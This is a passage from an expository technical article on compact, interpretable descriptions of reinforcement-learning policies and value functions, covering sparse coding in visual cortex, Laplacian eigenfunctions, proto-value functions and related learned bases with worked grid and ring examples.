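# Interpretable compact representations of learned policies and value functions

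## What is a compact, interpretable description of a policy or value function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The trained agent is usually a neural network with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and a person can't tell from reading them why the agent turns left. Researchers have therefore looked for shorter descriptions made of reusable parts that a person can understand individually and that together reproduce what the agent does or how much reward it can expect. Much of the inspiration comes from vision science. In the 1990s two researchers found that a few parts at a time are enough to rebuild small patches of nature photographs, and that the parts resemble the patterns to which cells in the early visual cortex respond. Whether the behaviour of agents can be divided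 into parts as neatly is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what exactly one divides.

### States, values and policies in a small grid

In one example, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid, and its state is the cell it occupies. At each step it picks one of four actions (up, down, left, right), and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. One corner cell is the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other cells give no reward. A discount factor γ = 0.9 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward that arrives after d steps is multiplied by 0.9^d. The return is the sum of discounted rewards in an episode, so an agent that starts four steps from the goal and walks straight to it has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66.

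A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. "Step towards the goal" is a policy for this grid. The value function V gives, for each state, the expected sum of discounted future rewards under a given policy. If the agent always steps towards the goal, V(s) = 0.9^d(s), where d(s) is the number of steps from cell s to the goal. V is then 1 at the goal, 0.9 next to it, and 0.43 in the far corner, eight steps away. The function Q gives the same expected sum for a state and an action, assuming the agent takes that action once and then follows the policy. In a cell on the edge of the grid two steps from the goal, Q is 0.81 for a step towards the goal, 0.73 for a bump into the wall, and 0.66 for a step away. An agent that has Q can act by choosing the action with the largest Q in its current state.

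Written out as a table, V has 25 entries. A shorter description uses basis functions, which are fixed functions over states, and approximates V by a weighted sum of several:

V(s) ≈ w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The number of terms the sum needs depends on the choice of functions. With 25 functions, each equal to 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, the sum can reproduce any V but compresses nothing. With the single function 0.9^d(s), one weight is enough, but choosing that function required already knowing V, and it becomes nearly useless if the goal moves to the opposite corner. A good basis has to represent many value functions well without being tuned to any one of them.

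### How sparse coding learns its parts

Sparse coding learns the parts from examples. Write one example as a column of numbers x (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel). Put the parts side by side as the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, and let a be the list of coefficients, the amount of each part that goes into x. The method searches for the dictionary and the coefficients that minimise, summed over all examples,

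‖x − Da‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

Da is the reconstructed example, so the first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term penalizes using parts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, nothing discourages spreading activity across the whole dictionary. At a very high λ, the optimal solution uses no parts and reconstructs nothing.

The absolute-value penalty can make coefficients exactly zero, not just small. To see why, suppose the dictionary holds a single part of length 1 with coefficient a, and let b be the part's inner product with x, which measures their overlap. Up to a constant, the objective is then (b − a)² + λ|a|. The minimum is at exactly a = 0 when b is between −λ/2 and λ/2. Outside that range, a equals b moved λ/2 closer to zero. A squared penalty, λa², would give a = b/(1 + λ), which shrinks every nonzero coefficient but sets none to zero. The absolute-value penalty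 also favours putting the weight on fewer coefficients. The coefficient pairs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same length, but their absolute values sum to 1 and about 1.41.

Training alternates between finding the best coefficients for each example while the dictionary is fixed and slightly adjusting the dictionary's parts to reduce the remaining error while the coefficients are fixed. Training must also limit the length of the parts, because doubling every part and halving every coefficient would otherwise halve the penalty on the coefficients without changing the reconstruction.

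The absolute-value penalty is itself a substitute for penalising the number of parts in use, because minimising that number exactly requires a search through combinations that quickly becomes intractable. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) found that, at equal sparsity, the absolute-value version needed about 5,000 parts to rebuild image patches as well as a closer approximation to the count did with 500. The size of a learned dictionary therefore partly reflects the choice of penalty and may not match the number of parts in the data.

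### Olshausen and Field's experiment

The primary visual cortex, V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each of its simple cells responds to a particular pattern of light and dark, called its receptive field. Physiologists had found that these fields are localised (confined to a small region), oriented (tuned to edges at a certain angle) and bandpass (selective for structure of a certain fineness). Earlier learning algorithms had failed to produce a full set of parts with all three properties. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tested whether learning a sparse code would produce such a set.

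They used ten 512-by-512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They filtered the photographs so that coarse detail would not dominate the squared error, extracted 16-by-16-pixel patches, and learned 192 parts from random starting values. The dictionary converged after about 400,000 patch presentations. The run they reported used the penalty log(1 + a²), suitably scaled, instead of |a|, but they got qualitatively similar parts with |a|.

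Nearly all of the 192 learned parts, apart from some coarse ones, were localised, oriented and bandpass. Together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. Their spatial-frequency bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, compared with roughly 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with roughly 2. Olshausen and Field called this reasonably similar, which seems fair, though the learned parts are visibly stubbier.

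Two controls make the result more convincing than the resemblance alone. One was principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions that capture the most variance. Its components spread across the whole patch, and most looked like no known receptive field. They looked identical when computed from images with the same balance of coarse and fine detail but scrambled phases, so they did not reflect the edges in the photographs. For the other control, Olshausen and Field ran their algorithm on artificial images composed from known parts (single pixels, gratings, and small overlapping striped patches). It recovered the parts in every case.

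### How much of V1 the result explains

The main later qualification is that the learned parts resemble only some of the neurons in V1. Rentzeperis and colleagues compared how sharply the learned parts and recorded macaque neurons are tuned to orientation. The parts clustered at the sharp end under every penalty they tried, while the neurons were spread almost evenly from sharp to broad. Larger dictionaries gave broader tuning, but the clustering remained. They concluded that the parts correspond to a subset of V1 neurons, provided that the recorded neurons were a fair sample.

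Older samples may well not have been fair. *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function* (2013) describes recordings from all cortical layers at once during natural movies. Models built from linear filters did best in layers II/III and IV, which suggests that earlier studies had oversampled the cells that such models fit. Olshausen himself took up the problem in a set of slides with the title *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*

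Sparseness is also a matter of degree. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used existing recordings of 453 V1 neurons in two macaques to train a neural network to predict each cell's response to a picture. Across 1.2 million pictures, the cells' predicted responses ranged continuously from very sparse to not sparse at all. Many of the non-sparse cells fired steadily at rest, faster for one kind of pattern and slower for another. These findings rest mostly on predicted responses, though the predicted and recorded sparseness of V1 cells correlated (r = 0.54).

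This is less damaging to sparse coding than it first appears. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* distinguishes population sparseness, where few neurons are active at once, from lifetime sparseness, where each neuron responds to few stimuli. Olshausen and Field's objective penalizes activity within each image, which concerns population sparseness, while the continuum among macaque cells concerns lifetime sparseness. Karantzas and colleagues themselves note that a population can stay sparse while its neurons are broadly tuned, as long as different stimuli activate different neurons.

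The model has also passed tests beyond the original resemblance. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, fed three sparse coding models the distorted input of animals reared under six abnormal visual conditions, and the models reproduced the receptive field changes observed in all six. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, obtained many of the nonlinear responses of V1 cells from a single sparse coding model, which weakens the objection that the theory covers only linear behaviour. Sparse coding is probably best regarded as a good account of one population of cells.

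### Low-dimensional, sparse and interpretable

People often use "low-dimensional", "sparse" and "interpretable" as if each implied the others. A description is low-dimensional if it has few parts in total, though it may use all of them at once. It is sparse if it uses only a few parts at a time, drawn from a set that may be large. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) gives a usable test for interpretability: a person should be able to predict how changing a variable would alter the input. For an agent, the natural counterpart is to predict how changing a part of the description would alter the agent's behaviour.

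Low-dimensional word representations are not always sparse or readable. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal components analysis, can compress statistics about a whole vocabulary into 300 numbers per word, but nearly all of them are non-zero. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues that compared this with a sparse, non-negative code. The two predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so predictive accuracy did not show which code people could read. In a test where people had to spot the word that did not belong among words scoring high on one dimension, precision was 46.33% for the singular value decomposition and 92.33% for the sparse code.

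Coefficients can be sparse even when the parts they weight are meaningless, as Olshausen and Field's experiment shows. Their dictionary was not small, with 192 parts for 256 pixels, and before training the parts were random noise. The coefficients still had a kurtosis (a measure of how peaked and long-tailed a distribution is) of 7.0, well above that of a bell curve, because the penalty on activity pushes coefficients toward zero whatever the dictionary contains. Training raised the kurtosis to 20. Anyone who reports sparse activity as evidence of meaningful parts therefore needs to show how sparse the activity would be with a random dictionary.

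An interpretable description can be large and dense. For example, a chess program might score a position by adding up five hundred named quantities, such as material, pawn structure and the safety of each king, nearly all of them non-zero in nearly every position. A player could understand each term and still not know why one move leads to a higher total than another.

### What would replace the photographs and the neurons

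The visual result depended on a natural dataset with recurring parts, an objective suited to images, and a check against neural data that the algorithm was not trained on. None of these automatically carries over to agents.

The states that an agent visits depend on its own policy, and someone designs the tasks it faces, whereas photographs of forests exist whatever the experimenter does. In the grid, the obvious dataset is the set of 25 value functions, one for each possible goal cell. A researcher who placed goals only along one wall would get different parts, and it would be hard to say which dataset was the natural one.

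Edges recur in photographs because the world is full of objects with boundaries. For an agent, the counterparts are plausibly doorways and dead ends, which shape the value function for many goals in the same building, or routines such as "go to the door", which occur in many policies. The existence of such parts is a hypothesis about each environment. An open grid without inner walls, for example, has few of them. Its 25 value functions are linearly independent, so no smaller set of parts can be linearly combined to reproduce all of them exactly.

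The analogy needs the most care in the choice of objective. A small squared error in values does not guarantee the right actions, whereas an image with a small squared error in its pixels generally looks about right. For the same 25 value functions, the single best part is a shallow dome, highest in the middle of the grid, and scaled copies of it capture about 97% of the summed squares. Yet an agent that climbed this dome would head for the middle cell whatever its goal, because all the information about the goal's location is in the remaining 3%. Conversely, adding 0.3 to every Q-value produces a large error but doesn't change any of the agent's choices. The objective for a decomposition meant to explain behaviour must therefore include errors in actions or return as well as errors in values.

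Policies have no known equivalent of the simple cells in vision that could serve as an independent check. The nearest substitute may be recordings from animals navigating and making choices, where the best-known candidates are grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations. Another check is to intervene on a part while the agent runs and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. Olshausen and Field's test on artificial images transfers most directly, by building an agent or a set of tasks out of known parts and seeing whether the method finds them.

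### Four things to take apart

"Decomposing a policy" can refer to quite different operations.

| What one decomposes | One example | One part | In the five-by-five grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single function over states | The function itself | A basis function | V for a goal in one corner |
| A collection of functions across tasks | The value function or policy for one task | A pattern over states that recurs across tasks | 25 value functions, one for each goal cell |
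| The parameters of policies | The parameters of one policy | A reusable direction or block of parameters | The weights of 25 small networks, one for each goal |
| The activations of a trained network | The activations in one state | A feature, meaning a direction in the activations | The output of one layer in each of the 25 cells |

Sparse coding learns a basis from many examples, so it can't learn one from a single function. The basis has to come from elsewhere, such as Laplacian eigenfunctions, which are computed from how the states connect. A collection of functions across tasks is the closest analogue of the image patches used in sparse coding. Activations provide plenty of data, since every visited state adds another example. However, a network can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Researchers separate these features with sparse autoencoders, small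 networks that reconstruct activations from a few active features.

A result about one of these objects may not hold for the others. A network that has memorised the best action for each of the 25 cells can have the same policy as one that computes the distance to the goal, and therefore the same compact description over states, but entirely different parameters and activations.

That difference bears on a basic question about trained agents, which is how far they model their environment and how far they rely on many learned heuristics. Watching the agent in familiar situations cannot answer it when both kinds of network would act alike. Heat maps of the parts of the input that matter are a popular alternative, but *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, cites evidence that they can mislead and recommends them mainly for generating hypotheses.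 A probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations, can test for distance to the goal, but only if someone thinks to test for it. A decomposition can in principle find parts that nobody had thought to look for. Suppose both networks also receive the goal's position as input. We would expect the network that computes distance to have a feature that weakens with distance from the goal and moves when the goal moves. The memorising network's features would stay tied to particular cells, and its behaviour would fail when the goal was somewhere new.

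## Does the environment supply a basis for value functions?

The value of a state depends on which states the agent can reach from it, so the layout of an environment constrains value functions even before anyone chooses a reward. If this constraint is strong enough, we can compute a basis from the layout alone, without example value functions. We can calculate exactly how strong the constraint is for an agent that moves at random.

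### Value as discounted visits

Number the states from 1 to n. Let r be the column of rewards, where r(s) is the reward for each step the agent spends in state s, and let P be the table whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability that an agent in s will be in s′ one step later under its policy. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

V = r + γPV

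This is Bellman's equation. Subtracting γPV from both sides gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The inverse exists because each row of P sums to 1 and γ is below 1. It equals the series I + γP + γ²P² + …. The entries of Pᵗ are the probabilities of getting from one state to another in exactly t steps, so each entry of the inverse is an expected discounted number of visits. Peter Dayan introduced this matrix in 1993 as the successor representation. Each column is the value function for a reward of 1 in a single state.

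The formula separates the reward's contribution from that of the environment and the policy. If the reward changes but the policy doesn't, the same inverse gives the new values.

### Why smooth functions dominate

Suppose that P is symmetric, so that a step from s to s′ is as likely as a step back. P then has n perpendicular eigenvectors, which are functions over states that P only rescales: Pe = λe. For such a function (I − γP)e = (1 − γλ)e, so the inverse multiplies it by 1/(1 − γλ). Any reward is a weighted sum of eigenvectors, r = Σ cᵢeᵢ, which gives

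V = Σ cᵢ eᵢ / (1 − γλᵢ)

Each component of the reward reappears in the value function with a gain that depends only on its eigenvalue, and the gain is highest for λ near 1. Those components are also the smoothest. For an eigenvector of length 1,

1 − λ = ½ Σ P(s, s′) (e(s) − e(s′))²

so λ is close to 1 when the function changes little from one step to the next. The matrix L = I − P is the graph Laplacian. It has the same eigenvectors as P, with eigenvalues μ = 1 − λ, and this is where Laplacian eigenfunctions get their name and their order from smooth to rough.

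An agent steps left or right at random around a ring of six states, with a reward of 1 in one state and γ = 0.9. The constant function has a gain of 10. Two functions that rise and fall once around the ring each have a gain of 1.82, two that rise and fall twice each have a gain of 0.69, and the one that alternates in sign from state to state has a gain of 0.53. The table shows the approximations of the value function and the reward that use only the three smoothest functions.

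| Distance from the reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 2.59 | 1.77 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Value from three functions | 2.27 | 1.97 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| Exact reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward from three functions | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.17 |

The three functions capture 98.9% of V's sum of squares but only half of the reward's. A reward in a single state has equally large components along all six functions, so the compression comes entirely from the gains.

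The 98.9% makes the approximation look better than it is, because the constant function accounts for 92.7% by itself and doesn't help the agent choose where to go. The other two functions capture 84% of the variation between states. That is enough here because the approximate values still fall with every step away from the reward, so an agent that always moved to the neighbour with the higher value would make the right moves. In a ring of 50 states, the gains fall off more slowly (seven functions have gains above 5), and three functions would no longer be enough.

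### Proto-value functions

Sridhar Mahadevan proposed in 2005 that agents should use Laplacian eigenfunctions as a general-purpose basis. He called them proto-value functions, since an agent can have them before it has met any reward. Mahadevan (2005), in *Representation Policy Iteration*, builds them into a complete learning algorithm:

1. The agent explores, for example by a random walk, and records its transitions.
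2. The algorithm links states that followed one another into a graph and computes the k smoothest eigenfunctions of its Laplacian. It makes a separate copy of each for every action, so that weighted sums can represent Q.
3. It finds the weights that best fit Q for the current policy by least squares, switches to the policy that picks the action with the highest Q, and repeats until the weights settle.

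The agent can also explore again with its improved policy and recompute the basis. The gain formula does not apply to step 3, because the policy there is no longer a random walk. Mahadevan thinks the random-walk basis remains useful for other policies, but this has to be tested by experiment.

His main test was a chain of 50 states with rewards in states 10 and 41, γ = 0.8 and 10,000 recorded transitions. He compared the eigenfunctions with two hand-made bases: polynomials in the state number and bell-shaped bumps spaced along the chain. The table shows in how many of the 50 states the final policy chose the wrong action, averaged over five runs.

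| Basis | About 5 functions | About 15 | About 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenfunctions | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Bell-shaped bumps | 20.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Polynomials | 4.0 | 34.4 | 36.0 |

The eigenfunctions were the only basis that worked at every size. The bumps did slightly better at the middle size, but five runs are too few to distinguish 2.8 from 3.0. Mahadevan also describes a run with 20 functions that found the exact policy. It must have been a good run, since runs with 25 functions averaged two errors. With five functions, the values fitted poorly but the policy was still nearly right, as in the ring.

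These functions appeal to anyone who wants to interpret them because their plots show features of the environment. In a grid of five rooms joined by single doors, the smoothest functions vary gently within each room and jump at the walls between rooms. Doorways are the kind of recurring part one hopes to find in value functions, and they appear here even though the data contains no value functions.

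### Bases built from the reward, and bases that ignore walls

If the reward is known, it makes sense to build the basis from it. Expanding the inverse (I − γP)⁻¹ as a series gives V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …, which suggests using r, Pr, P²r and so on as basis functions, known as a Krylov basis. Cutting the series after k terms leaves an error of at most γᵏ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. At γ = 0.9, it takes 22 terms to reduce this bound to a tenth of its initial value, though refitting the weights usually reduces the error.

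In 2007, Parr and colleagues proposed a related method that starts from a rough estimate V̂, adds its Bellman error, r + γPV̂ − V̂, as the next basis function, then refits and repeats. Starting from V̂ = 0, the first error is r and the next is a mixture of r and Pr. With exact errors, the method therefore produces the same span as the Krylov basis. Its practical advantage is that an agent can estimate Bellman errors from samples.

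In the six-state ring, the first three Krylov functions can match the exact values at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the reward. At distance 3 they are all zero, because no two-step walk reaches that far, so they give 0 where the true value is 1.20. If the reward moves to the opposite state, the old functions still give 0 there, and an agent next to the reward would move away from it. The three Laplacian functions do equally well wherever the reward is. A Krylov basis therefore describes one task and works well for the near future, while the Laplacian eigenfunctions describe the environment and work best for the slow, long-range part of the value function.

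Fixed Fourier bases consist of sines and cosines of the state's coordinates at increasing frequencies, and depend on neither the reward nor the transitions. On the ring, they are identical to the Laplacian eigenfunctions. The same is true in an open five-by-five grid with random moves, where each eigenfunction is the product of a cosine across and a cosine down. Recording transitions to compute a Laplacian is therefore unnecessary in such places. The two bases differ when there are walls, because cells on either side of a wall have nearly the same coordinates, and therefore nearly the same low-frequency cosines, even if the walk between them is long. A Fourier basis also requires coordinates, which the screen of a video game doesn't provide.

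### What would make a representation optimal

Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, ask which d basis functions would be best if the agent had to evaluate any policy it might adopt. For a fixed environment and reward, each policy's value function is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The weighted sums of the d basis functions form a flat d-dimensional slice through the origin. The error for a policy is the squared distance from its point to the slice, and the optimal representation is the slice with the smallest worst-case error.

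The worst error always occurs at a corner of the polytope's convex hull, and each corner is the value function of a deterministic policy. At most 2ⁿ of these value functions matter, which Bellemare and colleagues call adversarial value functions. Each belongs to a policy chosen to maximise the return from some states and minimise it from others. Finding even one of them for a given choice of states is NP-hard.

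A tractable version replaces the worst case with an average over a chosen collection of value functions. The best d basis functions are then the collection's first d principal components. Apart from a constant term, proto-value functions are the principal components when the collection consists of the random policy's value functions for n different rewards, one in each state. Those value functions are the columns of the successor representation. The environment therefore supplies a basis that is optimal for an agent that moves at random and is equally likely to find its reward in any state.

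Bellemare and colleagues tested how much the choice of collection matters by training networks to predict different collections of value functions from 16 learned features, in a grid of four rooms with 104 states. The features learned from a single value function captured little besides distance to the goal. Those from 1,000 random deterministic policies were even worse, because almost all such policies avoid the goal. Features from 1,000 approximate adversarial value functions picked out rooms and the paths between distant states, and an agent using them learned about as good a policy as one using proto-value functions. The adversarial functions required much more computation, so this small environment gives little reason to prefer them. The result also suggests that the random-walk basis is better for control than its derivation would lead one to expect.

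### Learning the eigenfunctions from samples

Computing eigenvectors exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, according to *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026). This is easy for 104 states but infeasible when the states are video-game screens. The alternative is to train a neural network that takes a state and outputs d numbers, one for each eigenfunction. The graph drawing objective, which Wu and colleagues brought to reinforcement learning in 2019, penalises the network when its outputs change between successive states. A second penalty keeps the d functions perpendicular and of length 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the first penalty by outputting zero everywhere.

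Any rotation of the d eigenfunctions (any set of perpendicular mixtures of them) scores equally well under this method. The network can still represent the same value functions, but its individual outputs are harder to interpret because one output may mix "which room" with "which end of the corridor". A 2021 fix gave the functions decreasing weights to single out the correct solution. Its success depends on settings that researchers could only tune by comparing the results with the true eigenvectors, which defeats the purpose of learning an approximation.

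Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, solved most of this with the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective, ALLO. Write uⱼ for the jth function and cⱼₖ = ⟨uⱼ, sg(uₖ)⟩ − δⱼₖ for the amount by which functions j and k violate the constraint, where δⱼₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Training minimises over the functions, and maximises over the multipliers β,

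Σⱼ ⟨uⱼ, Luⱼ⟩ + Σₖ≤ⱼ βⱼₖ cⱼₖ + b Σₖ≤ⱼ cⱼₖ²

The first sum measures roughness, and the other two enforce the constraints. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat uₖ as a constant. Each function is therefore adjusted to be perpendicular to earlier functions but not to later ones, which rules out blends of the eigenfunctions. Each multiplier βⱼⱼ settles at −2 times the eigenvalue of its function, so dividing it by −2 after training gives the eigenvalue.

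Gomez and colleagues prove that the correctly ordered eigenfunctions are the only stable solution when b is above 2 and no two eigenvalues are equal. The second condition fails in the ring, where each of the gains 1.82 and 0.69 belongs to two functions. Any rotation within such a pair is equally correct, so the second function is not unique. Symmetric environments generally have this problem. In tests on 12 grid environments with a million transitions each, ALLO came close to the true eigenfunctions in all but GridRoomSym-4, where repeated eigenvalues are a plausible reason for the exception. It beat the earlier method by a statistically significant margin in nine of the 12.

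*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) applies ALLO to Atari games. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns a Laplacian representation while it plays and uses it to discover options, which are behaviours lasting many steps. Smoothness over raw screens is a poor guide in these games, because much of what changes on a screen has nothing to do with the agent. The paper therefore pairs ALLO with a prediction task that makes the network focus on the effects of the agent's own actions.

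*Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) uses a different method to reach the same span. It starts from the successor representation, but because an Atari agent almost never sees the same screen twice, predicting visits to a single state is useless, so it counts visits to sets of states instead. A small network with random weights defines each set by classifying every screen as inside or outside it, with a threshold adjusted so that a chosen fraction of screens falls inside. A large network then learns to predict the discounted number of visits to each set under random play, and its last layer serves as the basis.

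They trained this network on recorded play without using the game's rewards, froze it, and let an agent learn only the linear weights that map its features to Q. Across 46 games, these features did better than features from three other kinds of pretraining or from an untrained network of the same size. In many games the agent was competitive with DQN, the standard deep reinforcement learning agent, after 3.75 million steps of play, compared with 50 million for DQN. The 3.75 million steps don't include the recorded play used to train the features.

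Two findings from Farebrother and colleagues fit poorly with the theory. Defining the sets by arbitrary hash codes, which scatter near-identical screens across different sets, gave poor features, so a good part of the benefit comes from the random networks' tendency to treat similar pictures alike. More tasks should also give a better estimate of the span, yet the largest network did best with 50 to 100 tasks and a smaller one with 10. The researchers do not explain why. The method also has a drawback for interpretation, because the theorem behind it determines only the span of the features, not the individual features.

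### Rewards outside the span

The eigenfunctions can approximate the reward instead of the value function. An agent that has learned in advance how to act for every weighted sum of k eigenfunctions could then take on a new task by fitting k weights to a few rewarded examples. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, prove how far wrong this can go. If V* is the optimal value function for the true reward and V*ₖ the one for its approximation, then in every state

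|V* − V*ₖ| ≤ ‖r‖_G / ((1 − γ)√μₖ)

Here μₖ is the largest Laplacian eigenvalue in the basis, and ‖r‖_G measures the roughness of the reward, with ‖r‖_G² = ½ Σ P(s, s′)(r(s) − r(s′))².

The proof starts from ‖r‖_G² = Σ μᵢcᵢ², where the cᵢ are the reward's components. Every discarded function has an eigenvalue of at least μₖ, so the squares of the discarded components sum to at most ‖r‖_G²/μₖ. The square root of that bounds the reward error in any one state. This error can recur at every later step, discounted by γ each time, so the resulting error in value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the bound on the reward error.

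The bound holds but is very loose. For the ring with three functions, ‖r‖_G = 1 and μₖ = 0.5, which gives a bound of 14.1. If the agent can choose its direction and collects the reward on arrival, its best plan is to step back and forth between the rewarded state and a neighbour, which is worth at most 5.26. Under the approximate reward from the table, the same plan is still optimal but has a value of 4.21, so the actual error is 1.05. Chandrasekar and Machado checked four rewards in the four-room grid and found that the bound was well above the actual error for small bases and closer for large ones. In their example with a goal in a single cell, five eigenfunctions approximate the reward so badly that the policy that is optimal for the approximate reward never reaches the goal.

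Their remedy is a second policy that picks a new set of k weights every few steps. The agent acts on each set until the next one is picked. In the four-room example, the agent reached the goal in three such stretches of six steps.

They measured the gain on three simulated robot bodies, with four tasks for each. The table gives the average improvement over fixed weights after 200,000 practice steps, for agents each pretrained on one of three datasets.

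| Body | 5 functions | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 98% | 15% | −3% | 0% |
| Quadruped | 4% | 3% | 23% | 26% |
| Walker | 444% | 447% | 59% | 72% |

Switching helps most when the basis is small. With one function, Cheetah's average improvement was 14,701%, mainly because its starting score was close to zero. The Keyboard also collected more reward during practice than a standard agent starting from scratch, although the standard agent had no pretraining data. For Quadruped, the Keyboard collected at least 2.5 times as much at every basis size.

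Quadruped with fixed weights did best with a single eigenfunction, which tracked the height of the torso. Torso height matters in all four of its tasks, and additional functions only made learning harder. This is the most interesting result for interpretability because a person can understand torso height immediately. It is also partly luck, since the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a body's slowest-changing quantity is the one its tasks reward.

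### Policies, doors and missing data

P depends on the policy as well as the environment. If the agent in the ring always moves clockwise, P is no longer symmetric, and neither are the values, which are 1.92 one step before the reward and 1.26 one step past it. The usual fix is to average P with its transpose. For the clockwise agent, this gives the random walk's matrix and therefore the same eigenfunctions. Three of them capture 68% of the variation in the clockwise agent's values, down from 84%. The smooth functions remain useful for a purposeful agent, but the gains that justified them no longer apply.

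When a policy visits some states more often than others, the average must also account for those frequencies. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that works for any policy that keeps returning to every state. They point out that two earlier papers, including the one that introduced ALLO, gave general formulas that hold only under strong assumptions, though the papers' main results still hold.

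They also prove a bound on the error in the value function itself, for an agent that maximises average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The first of the bound's two terms comes from discarding functions and is proportional to 1/√(μ₂μₖ₊₁), where μ₂ is the smallest eigenvalue above zero and μₖ₊₁ is the eigenvalue of the first discarded function. μ₂ is small when a few narrow passages, such as doors, connect large regions. The doors that make the eigenfunctions easy to read therefore also weaken the guarantee that they approximate values well.

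Experiments on 15-by-15 grids support the same conclusion. Giorgi and colleagues found that the error with 20 eigenfunctions rose as they blocked more passages between cells, up to 50, whether they computed the functions exactly or learned them. However, they measured absolute error, and values differ more between states when the agent takes longer to get around, so some of the rise may come from these larger differences rather than a worse basis.

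The second term in the bound comes from learning the functions imperfectly. It is proportional to √(2ε/(μₖ₊₁ − μₖ)), where ε is the amount by which training fell short of the best possible smoothness. The term is infinite if the last function kept and the first one discarded have equal eigenvalues (μₖ = μₖ₊₁). In the ring, this would happen with a basis of two functions, which splits a pair with equal eigenvalues. Nobody has yet worked out how many steps of experience it takes to reach a given ε, and Giorgi and colleagues do not answer this question.

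Small samples can also leave the graph disconnected. If the exploring agent never passes through the door between two rooms, the graph splits into two pieces, and a reward in one room adds nothing to the computed values in the other, however many eigenfunctions are used. Mahadevan's 10,000 transitions for 50 states left a wide margin against this. An agent in a large building has no such margin, because one corridor there may matter more than a thousand cells of open floor.

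### Low-dimensional but not sparse

Laplacian eigenfunctions are non-zero in almost every state. In the ring, the constant function and the cosine that peaks at the reward are both non-zero in all six states. The weights on the eigenfunctions are also dense, because a reward in one state has a component along nearly every function. A value function built from 20 eigenfunctions therefore uses all 20 in nearly every state, so the description is low-dimensional but no part of it is local.

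Proto-value functions are the principal components of the random walk's value functions, so they are closely analogous to the principal components of photographs, which failed to produce receptive fields when Olshausen and Field used them as a control. On open floors, proto-value functions are waves. Researchers have compared them to grid cells in the brain, but they are hard to use in an explanation. Saying that the value is high somewhere because waves three, seven and twelve all peak there is accurate but doesn't help a reader understand why.

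Diffusion wavelets, which Coifman and Maggioni developed in 2004, are a localised alternative built from the same P. The successor representation is also a product,

(I − γP)⁻¹ = (I + γP)(I + γ²P²)(I + γ⁴P⁴)…

in which each factor doubles the number of steps covered, so six factors account for the first 64 steps. Raising P to higher powers blurs any function over the states, and as the blur increases, fewer and broader functions suffice to describe what is left. The method chooses functions at each scale that are as localised as the blur allows, and the wavelets record the detail lost between one scale and the next. Mahadevan mentions them as a related approach and reports using them to store the powers of P compactly for fast policy evaluation.

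In a building, the finest wavelets would cover a few neighbouring cells, coarser ones a room, and the coarsest several rooms. The value function for a reward in the corner of one room would use the small wavelets near that corner and a few broad ones, and the coefficients of the small wavelets in other rooms would be zero. The full set can be as large as the number of states while each reward needs only a few wavelets, which is also the aim of sparse coding. However, the wavelets' shapes still come from the random walk, not from the values of trained agents. Methods such as non-negative matrix factorisation instead derive parts from the value functions themselves.

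## What does sparse coding find in value functions and policies?

To learn parts from an agent's values, researchers must first decide what counts as one example. With a single task, an example can be a state, and the parts must then reconstruct the agent's observation and predict future reward. With many tasks, an example can be the entire value function for one task, which is the closer analogue of a patch of a photograph. Researchers have tried both and found quite different parts.

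### A sparse code for each state

Ordinary sparse coding would describe the observation in each state by a few parts and take no notice of rewards. Le, Kumaraswamy and White (2017), in *Learning Sparse Representations in Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Coding*, added the value function to the objective. Each state s gets a code φ(s), a list of k numbers, most of which should be zero. Multiplying the code by a dictionary B should rebuild the observation x(s), and multiplying the same code by a list of weights w should give the value. Training minimises

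Σₛ d(s) [ (G(s) − φ(s)·w)² + ‖x(s) − φ(s)B‖² + β Σⱼ |φⱼ(s)| ] + β_B‖B‖² + β_w‖w‖²

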